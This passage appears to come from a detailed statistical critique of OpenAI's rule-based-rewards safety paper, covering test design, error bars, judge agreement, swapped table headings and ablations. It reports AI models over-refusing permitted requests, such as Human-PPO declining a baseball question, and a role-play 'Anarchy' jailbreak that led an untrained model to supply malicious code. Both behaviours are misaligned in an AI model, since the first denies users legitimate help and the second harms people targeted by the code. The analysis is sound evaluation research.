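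Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. As Mu and colleagues explain, OpenAI released the Gold set, the code for fitting the weights and some example data, but not the code for training the models.

### The tests and their overlap with training

The researchers used four safety tests. They also ran four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language to check that safety training had not made the models less capable.

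| Test | Prompts | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 588 safe, 565 for hard refusal, 185 for soft refusal | The training grader |
| XSTest | 198 safe | The training grader; separately, GPT-4 |
| WildChat | 790 that ModAPI had flagged as unsafe | The training grader; separately, ModAPI and Llama Guard 2 |
| Human evaluation | 283 safe, 70 for hard refusal, from XSTest and WildChat | Researchers on the team |

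The internal test overlaps most with training. Its prompts were new and researchers had labelled them by hand, but the same grader judged the responses using the same propositions. The test converted each probability to a yes or no, with a cut-off chosen on the Gold set, and did not use the fitted weights. If the grader misses some kind of harmful answer, RBR-PPO still goes unpenalised for it in both training and the test. Human-PPO learned from human ratings, so the overlap may favour RBR-PPO.

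On XSTest, GPT-4 also checks the responses for refusals, using the benchmark's own instructions for recognising them. The researchers removed 52 of the 250 safe questions because they fell outside the content policy. They don't list which ones, but most were probably XSTest's 50 privacy questions, since the policy has no privacy area. If so, the remaining test was considerably easier for a model like GPT-4. When Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions, and 15 of those were about privacy.

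The WildChat test used real users' prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times to reduce noise. ModAPI selected both the test prompts and the training prompts. Unsafe requests that it doesn't detect would be missing from both sets, so the test can't show how the models handle such requests. ModAPI was also one of the three judges. Llama Guard 2 was the only judge that had no part in training. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) describes it as a version of Llama 3 that sorts content into 11 categories of harm. Those categories are not OpenAI's policy, so Llama Guard 2 could mark as unsafe an answer that the policy allows.

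The selected prompts may also have been mostly sexual. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's public moderation filter on WildChat and found that 88.5% of the user messages it flagged were sexual. If ModAPI selected a similar mixture, the test mostly covers sexual content, which is one of the policy's four areas and has no rule for ordinary erotic fiction.

In the human evaluation, researchers judged one answer from each model to each prompt. The answers were in random order, and the researchers did not know which model had written each one. They also decided for themselves how the model should have responded to each prompt. This was the only one of the four tests in which people judged the answers, although the judges belonged to the team that developed the method.

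The evaluators' labels also cast doubt on how ModAPI selected prompts from WildChat. The evaluators considered 283 prompts safe. At most 198 of these came from XSTest, so at least 85 came from WildChat. At most 70 of the WildChat prompts called for a hard refusal, so the evaluators thought the model should answer more than half of them. If the 790 "unsafe" prompts in the separate WildChat test were similar, the policy allowed many of them, which would have raised every model's Not-Unsafe rate.

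## What OpenAI's three models scored

RBR-PPO refused far fewer safe requests than Human-PPO, but it gave unsafe answers more often. On flagged prompts from WildChat, 96.0% of its answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for Human-PPO. Among their main results, Mu and colleagues list F1 scores from the human evaluation of 97.1 for RBR-PPO, 91.7 for Human-PPO and 95.8 for Helpful-PPO, the model trained without safety data. RBR-PPO's lead over Human-PPO is largely due to the number of safe prompts in that evaluation, and it nearly disappears if Not-Unsafe covers only the prompts that called for a refusal.

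### The published scores

These are the results for the Large models, which are about the size of GPT-4. All figures are percentages except the F1 scores, which use the same 0 to 100 scale.

| Test and measure | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation, Not-Unsafe | 93.64 ± 1.3 | 100.00 ± 0.0 | 97.27 ± 0.9 |
| Human evaluation, Not-Overrefuse | 98.13 ± 0.8 | 84.70 ± 2.2 | 97.01 ± 1.0 |
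| Human evaluation, F1 | 95.8 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 1.3 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |
| Internal test, Not-Unsafe | 86.98 ± 1.6 | 99.04 ± 0.4 | 93.95 ± 1.1 |
| Internal test, Not-Overrefuse | 97.84 ± 0.7 | 84.40 ± 1.8 | 94.95 ± 1.0 |
| Internal test, F1 | 92.1 ± 0.9 | 91.1 ± 1.1 | 94.4 ± 0.7 |
| XSTest, not refused (training grader) | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| XSTest, not refused (GPT-4) | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
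| WildChat, safe (training grader) | 69.34 ± 0.7 | 99.82 ± 0.1 | 96.03 ± 0.3 |
| WildChat, safe (ModAPI) | 73.70 ± 0.7 | 98.99 ± 0.2 | 95.90 ± 0.3 |
| WildChat, safe (Llama Guard 2) | 85.67 ± 0.6 | 98.76 ± 0.2 | 95.19 ± 0.3 |
| MMLU | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 75.6 ± 0.8 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
| Lambada | 90.9 ± 1.3 | 91.9 ± 1.2 | 90.0 ± 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 ± 1.1 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 94.1 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 38.5 ± 2.0 | 39.8 ± 2.0 | 38.8 ± 2.0 |

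The number after each ± is the standard error, roughly how far the score would typically move if the researchers drew a different sample of prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Mu and colleagues say they averaged scores over five checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from late in training. The standard errors don't measure how much the scores would change if OpenAI retrained each model from scratch.

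The last four rows are capability tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects, Lambada tests predicting the last word of a passage, HellaSwag tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and GPQA has very hard science questions. Mu and colleagues conclude that RBR-PPO kept its capabilities, and the table is consistent with that. RBR-PPO has the lowest MMLU score, 1.5 points below Helpful-PPO. Based on the published errors, the 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of almost 4 points to a gain of about 1. The tests would have detected a large loss of capability, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

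### From percentages to counts

Some of these percentages correspond to very few answers. Mu and colleagues did not publish the counts, but most can be worked out from the percentages and standard errors. In the human evaluation, a Not-Unsafe score of 93.64% could mean 7 unsafe answers out of 110 or 21 out of 330. The published standard error of 1.3 points matches 330 answers, since with 110 it would be 2.3. The same reasoning gives 268 answers for Not-Overrefuse. Both totals are slightly lower than the test's 353 prompts and 283 safe prompts, so the researchers probably left some answers out.

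| Errors | Answers per model | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation, refusals of safe requests | 268 | 5 | 41 | 8 |
| Human evaluation, unsafe answers | 330 | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| XSTest, refusals (training grader) | 198 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| WildChat, unsafe answers (training grader) | 3,950 | 1,211 | 7 | 157 |

On XSTest, RBR-PPO refused only eight fewer prompts than Human-PPO (one versus nine). The difference is probably not due to chance. If the ten refusals were on ten different prompts, and each was equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But the test provides no evidence that rule-based rewards make a model less inclined to refuse than it would have been with no safety training. Helpful-PPO, which had no safety training, refused one question according to the training grader and none according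 to GPT-4.

If over-refusal is a reaction to alarming words, as Röttger and colleagues think, Helpful-PPO's near-perfect score makes sense, because its training included no unsafe requests from which to learn that reaction. Its score is effectively the ceiling, so XSTest can only measure how much over-refusal safety training adds. Safety training added almost none in RBR-PPO and about 4 or 5 percentage points in Human-PPO.

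Human-PPO's perfect safety score in the human evaluation also carries some uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of answers, and it gives zero when p is 0 or 1, as if the score were exact. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula often understates uncertainty in small tests and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which still gives a usable range when p is 0 or 1. For 0 unsafe answers out of 330, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.2%. If only the 70 prompts that called for a refusal could realistically produce an unsafe answer, the upper end rises to about 5%.

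Even so, Human-PPO was almost certainly safer than RBR-PPO. If the two models were equally safe, the chance that all nine unsafe answers would come from RBR-PPO would be 1 in 512.

The WildChat errors in the main table are too small, for a different reason. Each model answered each of the 790 prompts five times, and the published errors match the formula for 3,950 independent answers. Five answers to one prompt are not independent, since a model that writes something unsafe once will often do so again on the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers and recommends averaging the answers to each question first. In the worst case, where all five answers to each prompt agree, RBR-PPO's error would be 0.7 points instead of 0.3. The 3.8-point gap between RBR-PPO and Human-PPO would still be more than five times its error.

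### The lead over the model with no safety data

RBR-PPO's F1 score in the human evaluation is 1.3 points higher than Helpful-PPO's. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.7² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.1

The lead is therefore only slightly larger than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.4.

This calculation slightly overstates the standard error because the models answered the same prompts. Miller recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt, which removes the part of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder for both models, but this requires the individual results. As a rough guide, if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.75 and the interval would still barely include zero.

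RBR-PPO looks better in the counts than in the F1 scores. It gave 9 unsafe answers, compared with 21 for Helpful-PPO, and refused 3 more safe requests. The extra refusals could easily be chance, but the drop in unsafe answers is a little over two standard errors and more likely to be real. Removing more than half of the unsafe answers should be worth more than 1.3 points, and it would be if the safety score did not include so many answers to safe prompts.

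### How safe prompts raise the safety score

Not-Unsafe also counts responses to safe prompts, which made up about four in five responses in the human evaluation. Each unsafe response therefore lowers Not-Unsafe by only 0.3 points, although there were just 70 prompts the model should have refused. Not-Overrefuse counts only safe prompts, so each refusal of a safe request lowers it by 0.37 points. RBR-PPO gives more unsafe responses and Human-PPO refuses more safe requests, so counting safe prompts in Not-Unsafe favors RBR-PPO.

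To see how much this matters, suppose that all the unsafe answers came from the 70 prompts that called for a refusal. RBR-PPO was then unsafe on 9 of the 70, or 12.9%, and its Not-Unsafe falls from 97.3% to 87.1%. Its Not-Overrefuse stays at 97.0%, so:

F1 = 2 × 0.871 × 0.970 / (0.871 + 0.970) ≈ 0.918

Human-PPO gave no unsafe answers, so its F1 score stays at 91.7. The two models are level.

| Basis for the F1 score | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
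|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation, as published | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Human evaluation, safety on the 70 unsafe prompts only | 81.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| WildChat for safety, XSTest for refusals | 81.7 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Internal test, as published | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| Internal test, safety on the 750 unsafe prompts only | 86.0 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

The rows that are not "as published" are reconstructions, and the second row depends most on its assumption. If three of RBR-PPO's nine unsafe answers were replies to safe prompts, its score would be 94.1. If the excluded answers mean that only 62 unsafe prompts counted, it would be 90.9. With a sample of only 70, RBR-PPO's recomputed score also has a standard error of more than 2 points. The reconstruction shows that the published 5.4-point lead depends on the choice of denominator and that a reasonable alternative can remove it, but it doesn't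 prove that the two models are equally good.

The third row avoids the small sample by using the 3,950 WildChat answers for safety and XSTest for refusals, with the training grader judging both. The models are again nearly level, at 97.7 and 97.6. With the other two WildChat judges, RBR-PPO leads by 0.5 points or less, well within the uncertainty from XSTest alone. This comparison is also limited because it combines two separate tests, all three models answered at least 95% of the XSTest questions, and the policy probably allowed many of the flagged WildChat prompts.

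The recalculation changes the result for Helpful-PPO much more. In the published human evaluation, it ranks second, ahead of the model trained on human safety data, even though it gave 21 unsafe answers in a test with only 70 unsafe prompts. When safety is measured on those prompts, or on WildChat, its score drops to about 82, 10 to 16 points below RBR-PPO. So the dilution exaggerates the benefit of rule-based rewards over human safety data and hides most of their benefit over no safety data.

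OpenAI's announcement describes the safety measure as the share of unsafe prompts that the model correctly refuses. Safe prompts could not dilute such a measure, but the paper defines the measure differently. The announcement also calls the safety of the RBR-trained models comparable to that of models trained with human feedback, which is generous given that RBR training resulted in 157 unsafe answers and human feedback in 7.

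Whether Human-PPO is the better model depends on the mix of requests and how serious the harm from an unsafe answer could be. On the reconstructed figures, replacing it with RBR-PPO would mean about 13 more unsafe answers per 100 unsafe requests and about 12 fewer refusals per 100 safe ones. F1 gives these two changes equal weight. A general assistant that receives 50 borderline but acceptable requests for each unsafe one would avoid hundreds of refusals for every ten or so extra unsafe answers. Many developers would accept that, though one worried about rare but very serious harm might not. The scores can't show that either training method is better at a given level of caution, because the two models ended up at different levels.

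### Where the remaining lead comes from

On the internal test, RBR-PPO scored 94.4 and Human-PPO scored 91.1. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. RBR-PPO's lead comes entirely from safe requests, since Human-PPO's safety score is 5 points higher. Human-PPO refused 15.6% of the safe prompts and RBR-PPO refused 5.1%, which would be about 92 and 30 of the 588 safe prompts in the test.

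Limiting Not-Unsafe to the unsafe prompts shrinks this lead as well. If all the unsafe answers came from the 750 prompts that called for a hard or soft refusal, the scores become 92.0 and 90.8, and the 1.2-point difference is smaller than its standard error. This reconstruction is less certain than the one for the human evaluation, because the errors published for the internal test are about the size that 400 to 500 answers would give, not 1,338. The researchers may therefore have scored a subset with a different mix of prompts. If that subset contained mostly unsafe prompts, the published lead needs little or no correction.

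Human-PPO refused more than 15% of the safe prompts in the internal test but fewer than 5% of those in XSTest. The human evaluation may help explain the difference, because its safe prompts came partly from XSTest and partly from flagged WildChat conversations. Human-PPO refused 41 of those safe prompts. If it refused about 9 of the XSTest questions, as it did in the separate XSTest run, the other 32 refusals were among only 70 to 85 WildChat requests.

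| Safe requests in the human evaluation | Human-PPO refused | RBR-PPO refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest questions (about 198) | about 9, or 5% | about 1, or 0.5% |
| Flagged WildChat requests (70 to 85) | about 32, or 38–46% | about 7, or 8–10% |

This split is also a reconstruction, and it assumes that the evaluators recognised refusals on XSTest in much the same way as the automatic judges. But the difference is far too big for small disagreements to explain. Human-PPO did well on harmless questions that merely contained an alarming word, but it refused about two in five of the allowed requests that really were about sex, crime, hatred or self-harm.

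The internal test has many requests of this kind because its prompts are spread roughly evenly over the policy's categories, which include borderline requests in all four areas. The lead on the internal test therefore most likely comes from borderline requests about sensitive subjects, but Mu and colleagues report no scores by category that could confirm or rule this out.

RBR-PPO's advantage on those requests is large and practically important, but it appears on the tests that most resemble the training. ModAPI selected both the WildChat prompts and the training prompts, and the internal test uses the same policy categories as the reward. Human-PPO had little over-refusal on XSTest, which other researchers wrote for another purpose, so the rules had little room to improve on it.

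Human-PPO also refused at least one request that wasn't sensitive. In one of the paper's sample answers, it apologized and refused to answer the question about stealing a base in baseball. RBR-PPO and Helpful-PPO both answered it.

### How far the judges agree

The refusal counts are fairly dependable. On XSTest, the training grader and GPT-4 gave Human-PPO and RBR-PPO identical scores and differed by a single answer on Helpful-PPO. There is outside support for GPT-4 as a judge of refusals as well. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, collected 449 answers to XSTest prompts and had people label them as refusals or not. GPT-4, with instructions that the researchers had written for the task, scored 98.1 at finding the refusals. (That score is an F1 in the usual sense.)

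Judging whether an answer is unsafe is much harder. On WildChat, the three automatic judges all looked at the same answers, and they flagged these numbers as unsafe:

| Judge | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader | 1,211 | 7 | 157 |
| ModAPI | 1,039 | 40 | 162 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 566 | 49 | 190 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, so there is little doubt that Human-PPO was the safest on these prompts, but the gaps between the models vary by judge. RBR-PPO gave 22 times as many unsafe answers as Human-PPO according to the training grader, and about 4 times as many according to the other two judges. Its improvement over Helpful-PPO is 27 percentage points according to the training grader, 22 according to ModAPI and less than 10 according to Llama Guard 2.

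The two judges that had a part in RBR-PPO's training show the largest improvements, but RBR-PPO's figures don't support the idea that it learned to score well with them without becoming much safer. If it had learned to write unsafe answers that its own grader missed, Llama Guard 2 should have flagged many more answers than the grader did. It flagged only 33 more. It also flagged 42 more of Human-PPO's answers, and Human-PPO never trained against the grader. Most of the disagreement between the grader and Llama Guard 2 is over Helpful-PPO, where the grader flagged more than twice as many answers.

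Llama Guard 2 may have missed some of Helpful-PPO's unsafe answers. Rao and colleagues tested it on answers that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. It scored 78.2 when the user had asked directly, but 47.9 when the user had disguised the request or tried to trick the model. GPT-4 scored 81.3 and 73.6 respectively. Such tricks are common in real conversations, and Rao and colleagues took examples from WildChat. In one long conversation sampled in OpenAI's paper, the user sets up a character called Anarchy and then asks for malicious code disguised as a website. Helpful-PPO stayed in character and supplied the code. A model with no safety training would produce more answers like that, and Llama Guard 2 would be more likely to miss them than replies to direct requests.

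But the human evaluation supports Llama Guard 2's lower figure for Helpful-PPO. People found 21 unsafe answers from that model, and almost all of them must have been replies to the 132 to 155 prompts from WildChat. The resulting rate of 14% to 16% is close to Llama Guard 2's 14% and far below the 26% from ModAPI and the 31% from the training grader. For RBR-PPO, the same calculation gives 6% or 7%, a little above the rates from all three automatic judges. The evaluators knew OpenAI's policy thoroughly, so they were not simply applying different standards. Unless their sample of WildChat prompts was milder than the main one, the training grader and ModAPI probably flagged many of Helpful-PPO's answers that the policy allowed. In that case, RBR-PPO's true improvement over Helpful-PPO on these prompts is closer to 10 percentage points than to 27.

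All three judges rated about 99% or more of Human-PPO's answers safe, but this closer agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same answers, including answers to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, rated most of the advice answers unsafe. The six agreed more closely on requests about violence and other overt harms, which the model being judged had mostly refused.

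Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when they translated an answer into another language. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts on the advice answers 98.7% of the time, but it gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so a high match rate was almost certain. Corrected for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Human-PPO probably refused most of the WildChat prompts, and any competent judge will rate a short refusal safe.

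The three judges flagged similar numbers of RBR-PPO's answers (157, 162 and 190), but not necessarily the same ones. The number flagged by at least one judge could be anywhere from 190 (4.8% of the total), if the largest set contains the other two, to 509 (12.9%), if the sets don't overlap.

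## How strong the comparisons were and which parts mattered

Human-PPO, the model trained on human safety data, refused far more safe requests than RBR-PPO. The cause could be a general weakness of human data or a flaw in this dataset, which OpenAI had already fixed once. The researchers also trained more than a dozen smaller models to test what each part of their method contributes. Adding the rule score to a cautious reward model reduced over-refusal by 11 to 16 percentage points, which is the paper's best evidence that the rules themselves matter.

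### The human-data model that refused everything

The first version of Human-PPO refused every safe test prompt because only a third of the safe-prompt data used to train its reward model included a refusal marked as bad. The team noticed the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished.

To repair the data, Mu and colleagues took one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt and replaced it with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. They then retrained the reward model and the chat model.

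The repair paired every safe prompt with a refusal marked as bad, drawn from a short list. With 2,679 safe training prompts, each refusal on the list would appear about 54 times. From that much repetition, a reward model can learn to score those particular sentences low without learning much about when refusing is wrong. The researchers did not publish the list, so we can't tell how varied it was. But the repair did not eliminate over-refusal, since the repaired model still refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

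The repaired model was a fair baseline in some ways. The annotators had months of practice and detailed scoring instructions, and the researchers say that collecting good human data involves weekly audits and repeated clarifications. Many developers would do less. But the team fixed the one failure it had noticed and reports no further attempt to rebalance the data, although the Large Human-PPO still refused about 15% of safe requests. By contrast, the team repeatedly tested and rewrote the grader's instructions. Human-PPO looks like a realistic example of what a competent team gets from human data on its second try, which is probably not the best that human data can do.

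Later work suggests that balanced training data matters a great deal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation, without reinforcement learning. Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests to the training data cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The data was machine-generated and the compared datasets were not perfectly matched, but the result makes it plausible that better-chosen human examples would have closed some of the gap.

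Mu and colleagues argue that rules avoid this kind of failure. If the chat model refuses a safe request during training, the rule score penalises that answer directly, so no network has to infer from examples that such refusals are bad. Mistakes are also quicker to fix, because a change to the grader's instructions applies to every answer at once.

The argument is sound for the failure OpenAI had, but wrong prompt labels can cause a similar failure with rule-based rewards. Annotators disagreed with about 10% of the automatic "hard refusal" labels, which would be roughly 250 training prompts. If most of those requests were safe, the rules rewarded the model for refusing them.

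### Two column headings that appear to be swapped

Nearly all the detailed evidence about the parts of the method comes from Medium models, which are far smaller than the Large ones. The researchers tested them on the internal prompts and reported the scores in an appendix table. Two of the table's headings, Not-Overrefuse and Not-Unsafe, appear to be swapped for most rows. As printed, the table has Human-PPO hardly ever refusing a safe request and giving disallowed content in a quarter of its answers, which is the opposite of how the researchers describe it.

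The main text contains enough specific statements to check several rows:

| Statement in the text | With the headings as printed | With the headings exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Human data makes the model much safer but raises over-refusal | Not-Unsafe 75.3%, over-refusal 0.7% | Not-Unsafe 99.3%, over-refusal 24.7% |
| Helpful-PPO became safer during reinforcement learning | Not-Unsafe falls from 97.3% to 95.6% | Not-Unsafe rises from 71.1% to 84.9% |
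| Adding the RBR to the human-data reward model cuts over-refusal by 16% | Over-refusal rises by 3.1 points | Over-refusal falls by 16.4 points |
| Adding the RBR to the outdated-data reward model improves safety and cuts over-refusal by 10% | Over-refusal falls by 10.7 points, Not-Unsafe rises by 1.1 | Over-refusal falls by 1.1 points, Not-Unsafe rises by 10.7 |

The first three statements match the table only if its headings are swapped, but the last matches only if they are left as printed. So the two rows for models that went through reinforcement learning with outdated safety data seem correct as printed.

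Most of the remaining rows also fit the exchanged headings. The researchers write that the model without synthetic fine-tuning refuses more than RBR-PPO, and that hand-set weights can make a model about as safe as Human-PPO with far fewer refusals. The table supports both statements only if the headings are exchanged. A few rows fit either set of headings, including the one for the model trained without a reward model score on safety prompts, and the researchers don't discuss some of the others in the text. The error may have come from assembling the table from two sources, but that's a guess.

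The later NeurIPS version of the paper has the same numbers under the same headings, so it doesn't resolve the problem. OpenAI's announcement describes the human-data models as "very safe and less useful", which supports swapping the headings. The F1 scores are correct either way because the formula treats the two rates alike. All the Medium figures that follow use the swapped headings, except those for the outdated-data models.

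### How large a gap has to be

The published figures for each Medium model appear to come from a single training run. The five late checkpoints that the researchers average share a starting model, training data and nearly all of their updates, so they can't show how a second run's results would differ.

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Mu and colleagues estimate that running their whole process once on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take, in the worst case, five days on 16 GPUs.

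Other researchers have measured how much safety scores change between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on groups of five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the share of successful attacks had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points across three seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The order of the training examples accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into complying) succeeded.

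None of these studies used PPO, so they offer only a rough guide. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5, and a gap of less than 7 points could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the low end of the range, a gap of 1.5 points would be meaningful. OpenAI's standard errors for these scores, which mostly reflect the limited number of test prompts, range from 0.4 to 2.2 points. Gaps of 10 points or more are therefore fairly unlikely to be chance, but gaps of 2 or 3 points could be.

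### Adding the rule score and changing nothing else

Three pairs of Medium models can isolate the effect of the rule score, unlike the comparison of RBR-PPO with Helpful-PPO. The models in each pair have the same listed example answers, reward model and types of prompt, but only one has the RBR.

| Data behind the reward model | RBR | Not-Unsafe | Not-Overrefuse | F1 | F1, safety on unsafe prompts only |
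|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | No | 89.2 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness only | Yes | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Human safety data | No | 99.3 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Human safety data | Yes | 96.2 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| Outdated safety data | No | 96.8 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Outdated safety data | Yes | 97.9 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 93.4 |

The last column is a reconstruction that uses the same method and assumptions as the one for the Large models' internal test.

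The rule score had a different effect in each pair. The helpful-only reward model was too permissive, and adding the rules cut unsafe answers from 10.8% to 5.5%, with about 2 points more over-refusal. The human-data reward model was too cautious, and adding the rules cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3% but raised unsafe answers from 0.7% to 3.8%. Both errors fell only with the outdated data. The 10.7-point fall in over-refusal there is much more convincing than the 1.1-point improvement in safety, which is about the size of its standard error.

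The three models with rules scored within 0.3 points of each other on F1, while the models without rules ranged from 85.7 to 92.3. A developer who already has a reward model with the wrong level of caution could find this more useful than the headline comparison, because the rules corrected both too much and too little caution without any new human comparisons. Mu and colleagues did not report the hardest test, adding the rules to the first human-data reward model, which had produced a model that refused everything.

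The correction in the last column removes most of RBR-PPO's lead among the Large models but has much less effect among the Medium ones. The Medium RBR-PPO still beats the Medium Human-PPO by 6.5 points, because the Medium Human-PPO refused almost a quarter of the safe requests. The Large Human-PPO refused 15.6% on the same test, so the rules presumably had less over-refusal to reduce at that size.

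In the same table of results, Human-PPO's caution evidently came from reinforcement learning with the repaired reward model rather than from the ideal answers that annotators had written or selected. Before reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on human examples had a Not-Unsafe of 90.9% and refused 11.3% of safe requests. The model fine-tuned on synthetic examples was almost identical, at 89.7% and 10.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised the first model's over-refusal to 24.7% and lowered the second's to 6.3%.

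### Weights, reward model and example answers

The researchers also removed or replaced other parts of the method. In the table below, refusal style is the share of answers to hard-refusal prompts that have exactly the form the policy requires.

| Medium model | Not-Unsafe | Not-Overrefuse | F1 | Refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBR-PPO | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 2.9 |
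| Hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 67.5 |
| No reward model score on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 74.4 |
| No synthetic fine-tuning | 95.8 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 61.7 |
| Synthetic fine-tuning, no RBR | 89.2 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Helpful-PPO | 84.9 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| Human-PPO | 99.3 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Human data cut to 518 answers | 94.9 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 1.2 |

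Fitting the weights mattered less for over-refusal and unsafe compliance than one might expect. The model trained with the hand-set weights from the baseball example scored within a point of RBR-PPO on F1, but its refusals almost never had the desired form. The weights were apparently large enough to make the model refuse, but too small to make it use that form.

Multiplying those weights by ten moves the model along the trade-off, with 4 points more safety and 6 points more over-refusal than RBR-PPO. This run is more informative than it looks, because it allows a comparison at nearly equal safety, which the Large models did not. The Medium model with the larger weights is nearly as safe as Human-PPO (98.6% against 99.3%, a gap that could be chance) but refused 12.3% of safe requests instead of 24.7%. With about the same level of safety, the rules halved over-refusal. That is a real improvement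 over this particular human-data model. (The appendix also lists a third fixed-weight model, with an F1 score of 89.5, that the text never explains.)

Dropping the reward model's score on safety prompts made both error rates slightly worse, by 0.4 and 2.4 points, which could easily be noise. So the rules can control refusals largely on their own. The reward model may still be needed to keep helpful answers good, since neither error rate measures their quality and the grader was least reliable at judging it.

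Without the synthetic example answers, over-refusal rose by 4.9 points and safety by 1.3. Mu and colleagues describe the models trained without certain steps as lying at different points on the frontier of best available trade-offs. That description is generous for this model, which lost a good deal of helpfulness for a safety gain within the margin of error. Showing the model good answers before reinforcement learning probably helps, but one run of each model isn't enough to be sure.

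The opposite test kept the example answers and the safety prompts but left out the rule score. The resulting model gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time, compared with 15.1% for Helpful-PPO, and over-refused equally often. The examples had taught the model to refuse in the desired form 56.2% of the time, but that figure fell to zero after reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward model, which didn't score the form of refusals.

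The last row tests whether rules need less human data. RBR-PPO used 518 hand-labelled answers, so the researchers cut the human safety data to the same number. That is about 2% of the original amount, assuming annotators supplied four answers for every training prompt. The resulting model was 4.4 points less safe than the full Human-PPO, and its refusal rate on safe requests was 3.8 points higher. Both changes are surprisingly small given how much data was removed, but the desired refusal style almost disappeared.

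RBR-PPO did far better than this model, but the two were not closely matched. The researchers marked each of their 518 answers for many separate propositions, whereas an annotator gives each answer a single rating. RBR-PPO also had about 27,000 machine-generated answers and a grader comparable in size to GPT-4. Mu and colleagues call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets. It does support the claim that rules save human labour, provided the developer already has a very capable model to do the grading.

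### Grader size and the mix of prompts

How capable does the grader have to be? The researchers trained Medium models with graders of all four sizes. Safety stayed about constant, and over-refusal fell as the grader grew. They show this only in a graph, but they do give numbers for how often the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one:

| Type of prompt | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
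|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Safe request | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

With the Small grader, the reward made about 20 times as many mistakes on safe requests as on those that called for a hard refusal. A model trained with a weak grader therefore still learns to refuse dangerous requests but gets unreliable guidance about safe ones, which fits the pattern in over-refusal. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle ones and good again with the largest. The researchers think that small graders mostly encourage refusing, so the model gets good at refusing, and that only the largest grader can also discourage needless refusals and judge style.

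Using a better grader was one of the few changes that reduced over-refusal without increasing unsafe compliance. But this means the results depend on an expensive grader, and a developer who copies the method with a small one can expect a more cautious model than OpenAI's.

Changing the mix of prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When the researchers raised the proportion of hard-refusal prompts relative to safe ones, the model became safer but refused more. Increasing the share of safety prompts among all reinforcement learning prompts had a similar but milder effect and clearly improved refusal style. The exception was soft refusals, which the default model styled poorly. Using as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones, instead of about a quarter as many, improved their style without hurting the other safety measures.

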